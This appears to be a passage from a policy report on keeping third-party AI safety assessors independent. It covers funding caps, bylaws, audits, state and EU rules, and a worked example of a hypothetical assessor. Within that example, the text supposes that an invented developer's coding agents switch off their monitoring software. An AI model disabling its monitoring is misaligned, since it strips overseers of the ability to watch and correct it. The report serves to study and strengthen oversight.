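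Lawmakers can limit that power by giving the right of access to every assessor that meets published criteria, instead of to those an agency selects. Assessors should be able to enforce the right in court themselves. To withdraw an assessor's licence, an agency should have to prove specific grounds to a judge, and the assessor should keep its access until the judge rules, except in a security emergency. Developers would then need some protection from too many applicants, such as a limit of three assessors at a time, drawn by lot from those that qualify.

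## Enforcing the rules and testing the whole design

A board that sets a funding cap can usually also vote to raise it. Directors are most likely to find reasons for an exception when the cap blocks a large gift that would save jobs. Someone outside the board therefore needs the power to enforce its rules.

### Who can enforce a rule against the board

#### Entrenched bylaws

An assessor's founding documents can make a rule hard to change by requiring a supermajority, the consent of an outside body or a waiting period. On a nine-member board, a seven-vote requirement lets any three directors block a change. If three outside bodies each appoint three directors, one body's appointees can block a change on their own.

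The same requirement also makes bad rules hard to change. A designer can relax it by letting a simple majority tighten a safeguard and requiring seven votes only to loosen one. But five hostile directors could then cut the funding cap from 20% to 2% and force the assessor to return most of its money. A tighter cap should therefore apply only to new gifts and take effect a year after the vote.

A requirement for outside consent is harder to get around. At Meta's Oversight Board, for example, the trustees must agree before anyone ends a member's contract. Such a requirement works only if the outside body can go to court when the assessment body's board ignores it. In most US states the attorney general polices charities, and outsiders seldom have the right to sue a charity for breaking its own bylaws, so the founding documents should give the appointing bodies that right.

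A board can also leave a rule unchanged and keep waiving it. Kroll's exemption from the credit rating cap and the permission to rehire chemical weapons inspectors both outlasted their first deadlines. A waiver clause could read:

A waiver must state the rule being waived, the reason, the check that replaces the rule, and an end date within 12 months. Seven directors must approve it, and the assessor publishes it within 30 days. A renewal also needs the consent of two of the three appointing bodies.

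#### An outside compliance audit

A compliance auditor checks whether the assessor followed its own rules on money, conflicts and appointments. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, has evaluators complete their own checklist, so an outside audit would add an independent check. The assessor should not choose the auditor, because that would recreate the issuer-pays problem. The appointing bodies could instead choose one for a single term at a fixed fee.

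Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar review of IVOs' work. The body that designates IVOs would examine randomly chosen assessments, high-consequence ones, and any that drew credible complaints. It would set deadlines for correcting minor problems, make the IVO pay for new tests if its conclusions lacked support, and pause new assignments after serious or repeated failures. They also suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work, as some forensic laboratories do. A compliance auditor could use the same method by arranging two small donations with a hidden link and checking whether the assessor's staff find it.

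#### Funder contracts

A grant agreement can make the safeguards a condition of payment. This is quick to set up and costs little, but a funder who dislikes a report could search the assessor's files for a technical breach and stop paying. The agreement should therefore let an arbiter decide whether a breach occurred, and send any forfeited money to another assessor so that the funder saves nothing by finding fault.

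#### Legal designation

A state that designates assessors can also suspend them, and a public agency is harder to ignore than a clause in a grant. Ohio's proposed IVO law would let the state revoke a designation if the assessor's independence is compromised or its methods become obsolete. But the threat of losing a designation depends on demand for designated assessors, and most current laws don't require developers to use one.

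The audit is the most important of these four, because courts, funders and agencies can act on a breach only after someone notices it. A new assessor could start with an audit and entrenched bylaws, since neither requires legislation.

### What current rules mean by "independent"

| Rule | What it asks | Funding limit, look-back period or board-appointment rule | Who picks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
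| California SB 813 | No pay that depends on results; no operational or management dependence on the assessed party | None | The company, if it wants one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Financial independence, competence and conflict screening | None in the published summaries | The developer |
| Connecticut pilot | State approval of up to five IVOs | None listed by Kalkar and colleagues | Companies volunteer for assessment by an approved IVO |
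| EU criteria for external evaluators | Freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence | None in the Commission's announcement; a scoring system is in development | The provider, for evaluations it commissions |
| White House accord | An "independent external auditor" | None | The company |

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates. Each year, it must report changes to its governance policies and changes in its funding that bear on its independence. If it redacts anything from those documents, it must explain why and keep the original for five years.

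An assessor that earned 90% of its income from one developer could meet the payment rule if the fee was ordinary and didn't depend on the result. But the agency must also consider whether financial relationships affect the assessor's judgement, so it might still reject the assessor. Another clause requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. This could introduce a numerical limit, such as the 15% threshold for fees from one client in the international ethics code for accountants.

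Much therefore depends on who helps to write the criteria. The law requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Would-be IVOs also have an interest in the criteria. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, described the bill's sponsor, Fathom, as "an entity with hopes of becoming" a designated verifier. BSA, a software industry association, opposed the bill partly because it thought the safeguards for IVOs' competence and credibility were inadequate. BSA's members may prefer less regulation, but the enacted text leaves most of those safeguards for the agency to write. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence.

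Illinois goes further by making the audit compulsory. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large frontier developers must retain an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law has detailed requirements for competence, conflict screening and publication. According to Carahsoft, a technology distributor, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days.

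A ban on financial interests clearly covers shares, but it is less clear whether an auditor that gets 60% of its fees from one developer is financially independent of that developer. The audit also covers compliance with the developer's own safety framework, so the developer writes part of the standard it is audited against.

Under Connecticut's pilot, enacted in May 2026, the state's Department of Consumer Protection approves the IVOs. Companies that pass can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. California's law also treats an audit as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit. Because a favourable report can help a company in court, companies have another reason to look for a lenient assessor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.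 It gives the example of New York City's 2021 audit law for AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

The EU's AI Office proposes scoring evaluators instead. It presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, and they suggested clarifications, including on the criteria for scoring financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office may still change its views. Scores can capture degrees of dependence that a yes-or-no test misses, but if the office adds skill and independence together, a brilliant team that depends on one developer could outscore a good team that doesn't. A minimum score for each would prevent that.

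The White House accord has the least detail and the earliest deadline. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce it. In December the six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

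The companies will therefore choose their auditors a year before California has to publish its criteria. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another commercial auditor, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Auditors who call for entry rules may want fewer competitors, but careful work does cost more, as the cheap audits in Gujarat showed.

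Congress is considering stricter duties under the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, which would require the largest developers to be assessed by a licensed IVO every six months. A separate House discussion draft would make IVOs immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Immunity would stop developers from using lawsuits to silence assessors, but it would also prevent anyone from suing an assessor for carelessness.

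### An assessor with all the safeguards

Suppose a new nonprofit called Plover adopts every safeguard at once. It has the following design:

- *Money.* Plover spends $10 million a year and raises the same amount. Its four largest donors give $2.0 million, $1.8 million, $1.5 million and $1.5 million. Small, unconnected donors give the other $3.2 million. It has a $3 million reserve and could save $500,000 a year without dropping an assessment.
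- *Cap.* No donor group may give more than 20% of budgeted costs, or $2 million. Plover also checks each group's share of actual income every quarter.
- *Grouping.* Gifts under common control or from a common source count together towards the cap. Shared financial exposure to an assessed company leads to disclosure and an outside review of the findings.
- *Board.* Three outside bodies take turns filling nine seats, one each year, for single nine-year terms. The remaining directors fill early vacancies.
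- *Conflict register.* An outside lawyer keeps it. Staff report new interests within two working days, and a tester who replies to a recruiter from the assessed company leaves the assessment.
- *Challenger.* A $400,000 budget pays for someone to reread the logs, re-run tests and publish a dissent.
- *Enforcement.* Loosening a rule takes seven votes, the consent of two appointing bodies and six months' notice. The appointing bodies choose a compliance auditor, who reports every year.

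Plover assesses Quillon, the invented AI developer.

#### A donor splits a gift

An investor in Quillon wants to give Plover $3.5 million next year. She offers $1.9 million through her foundation and $900,000 through a donor-advised fund. A former business partner gives the remaining $700,000, which the investor will secretly repay.

Plover applies the affiliation map before any money arrives. The map groups the foundation and the donor-advised fund because they are under common control, so Plover accepts only $2.0 million of the $2.8 million. When Plover reports on Quillon, it must also disclose the investor's shareholding and have an outsider check the findings.

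The partner's $700,000 gets through because he signs a false declaration and has no visible tie to the investor. She now supplies $2.7 million, or 27% of the budget. The compliance auditor may ask him to prove where the money came from, but that could be a year later. If he admits he lied, Plover returns the money and publishes the false statement. If he lies again convincingly, or if she repays him with a favour three years later, Plover will probably never find out.

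#### A large funder leaves after a bad report

In March, Plover reports that Quillon's coding agents have been switching off their monitoring software. Plover's largest donor, a foundation that owns Quillon shares, withdraws its $2.0 million.

The reserve starts covering the loss at the first missed payment. After savings, Plover is short $1.5 million a year, so the reserve lasts two years. The second-largest donor's share of income rises from 18% to 22.5%, although that donor is giving no more than before. Plover publishes the new share within 30 days and has 18 months to raise $1 million from other sources, which would bring the donor's share down to 20%.

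The cap cannot stop other donors from leaving after the foundation does. If the two that give $1.5 million each take its departure as a sign of poor work and leave too, Plover is short by $4.5 million a year and the reserve lasts eight months, though nobody has broken a rule. The staff have also learned that a harsh report can lose them funding, which may affect the next report. The challenger can check for this effect by comparing how Plover worded similar evidence before and after March.

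#### A government replaces directors

Suppose a government wants a friendlier board and can dictate the choices of one appointing body, a national academy whose president it appoints. The board's nine seats come up in turn, so the academy fills only one or two of them in four years. If the government also wins over a second body, the two together fill at most three seats, and it needs five for a majority. Resignations don't help the government.

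The board is therefore slow to capture, but the government has a faster way to put pressure on Plover if it is a designated IVO. Under SB 813, when California's agency writes its suspension procedures, it must consider conduct that "reasonably calls into question the integrity, objectivity, or competence" of an IVO. An official could try to apply that phrase to an unwelcome report. The statute doesn't require a hearing before a suspension, though the agency may add one. If suspended, Plover could keep publishing as a private body, but it might lose any client that needed a designated assessor. An appeal could take months, during which Plover would have to rely on its reserve.

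#### A company offers jobs to the staff

Quillon's recruiters write to four of the six people testing its models and offer three times their salaries. One ignores the message, one replies and tells nobody, and two reply and report it. Within days, the lawyer takes the two who reported it off the assessment, and a colleague starts rechecking their work.

The register removes testers fastest when they report honestly. Plover has already lost a third of its team this way, and would have lost two-thirds if all four testers Quillon approached had replied and reported it. Quillon could therefore cripple an assessment by trying to recruit the testers. To discourage this, the access contract should extend the deadline while Plover replaces them, and let Plover publish how many testers the developer approached. A ban on recruiting during an assessment would be stronger, but agreements not to hire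 can break competition law, so Plover would need legal advice first.

If the silent tester later joins Quillon, Plover will review the past year's work. The challenger may already have found errors in it by rereading the logs. Neither Plover nor the challenger would easily find a test that the tester decided not to suggest.

The attacks do more damage when they coincide. If its largest funder has just left, Plover may have to freeze salaries in the same month that Quillon offers Plover's staff three times their current pay.

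### When safeguards conflict

Grouping affiliated donors strictly makes a funding cap harder to meet. Under a 20% cap, five donor groups of equal size can fund the whole budget. If the affiliation map merges them into four, those four can supply at most 80%, and the assessor must raise the other 20% from unconnected donors. With three groups, it must raise 40%. Each connection on the map can therefore cost the assessor money, so Plover's compliance auditor should check staff decisions to keep donors separate more carefully than decisions to group them.

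A ban on consulting can have the same effect. Kalkar and colleagues would stop IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, which removes a serious conflict of interest. But suppose a commercial assessor earns $10 million, including $3 million from such advice. When it gives up that $3 million, a client that pays $1.8 million only for assessments goes from 18% of the assessor's income to almost 26%, which breaks the assessor's cap.

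Recusal, cooling-off periods and term limits all reduce an already small pool of experts. If each rule independently excluded 30% of qualified people, only about a third would remain, leaving 21 of 60 specialists for all assessors to share. The real number might be higher, because the rules would often exclude the same people, but those people could well be the most experienced. Training more evaluators is the only remedy that doesn't weaken a rule, and it takes years. Until then, an assessor may need waivers for some specialists, with a colleague checking their judgement calls.

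Checks also delay publication. The challenger has ten working days, the authors have five to answer, and an extension adds five more. If the developer then gets ten days to request redactions and an arbiter gets five to settle disputes, a finished draft waits 35 working days, or seven weeks, and the developer may have released the model by then. Running the challenge and redaction processes at the same time cuts the wait to four weeks, though a late correction may need a second redaction check.

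When two safeguards conflict, the assessor should relax the one whose failure outsiders could still detect. If it discloses that it broke the funding cap, readers can discount its findings accordingly. It should give up the right to publish only as a last resort, because readers can't adjust for a report they never see.

### An outsider's checklist

A journalist, regulator or donor can judge much of this from records, without any technical knowledge of AI.

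| Record to request | Warning sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Each donor group's share of income over five years, with conditions and free services | One group stays above the cap, or the figures omit free model use | Another donor left suddenly |
| Every waiver, with its reason and end date | The board renews the same waiver repeatedly | A published start-up schedule |
| Dates on which staff acquired, reported and published each interest | Disclosure comes after the report, or after a journalist asks | The person learned late of a relative's shares |
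| A list of every assessment begun, with its outcome | Finished work without a published finding | A security risk that an outsider has confirmed |
| Access contracts and the number of redactions | The developer approves the text or picks the tests | The developer may correct only factual errors |
| Bylaws, appointers and the end date of each term | Seats stay empty, or the rules change after a disputed report | Two candidates withdrew |
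| Number of challenges, and of conclusions they changed | The challenger never changes anything | The role is only a few months old |
| The latest compliance audit and the reply to it | The assessor chose its own auditor | It is in its first year |

Outsiders checking an assessment body's funding can easily miss free services. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. An outsider should ask for the body's accounts and for what it would have cost to buy such help.

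*Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter to bodies that set standards for companies, offers a model for two of these requests. It asks those bodies to publish the sources, amounts and conditions of their funding and to show how they dealt with outside comments. An AI assessor could publish a list of the changes a developer requested in a draft and say which it accepted.

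A single warning sign is rarely conclusive. A small assessor, for example, may disclose a conflict late because nobody had time to update a web page. A pattern of warning signs matters more. If an assessor waives its funding cap for the same donor three years in a row, and its unpublished findings all concern companies in which that donor has invested, an outsider has good reason to stop relying on its reports until it explains.

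### Why favourable reports prove nothing by themselves

Assessors sometimes point to their record. Suppose one has examined ten AI systems and found all ten acceptably safe. An assessor that always obliged its clients would produce the same record. An honest one would produce it about 35% of the time if each system had a 90% chance of being acceptably safe, but only about 0.1% of the time if the chance was 50%. Readers therefore can't judge the record without knowing how safe the systems were, which the reports were supposed to establish.

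The published record may also be incomplete. If an assessor finds fault with eight of the 20 systems it examines, but developers can withdraw silently before publication, the public may see only the 12 favourable reports. A developer's rival may be paying for harsh reports, so these do not prove independence either.

A test with a known answer is more informative. A regulator could have an outside team plant ten faults in a copy of a model, without telling anyone at the assessor what they are, and count how many the assessor reports. If it reports nine, that is good evidence of its skill and of its willingness to report faults when it doesn't know who is checking. To test whether money affects the result, the regulator could repeat the exercise with a model from the assessor's largest client.
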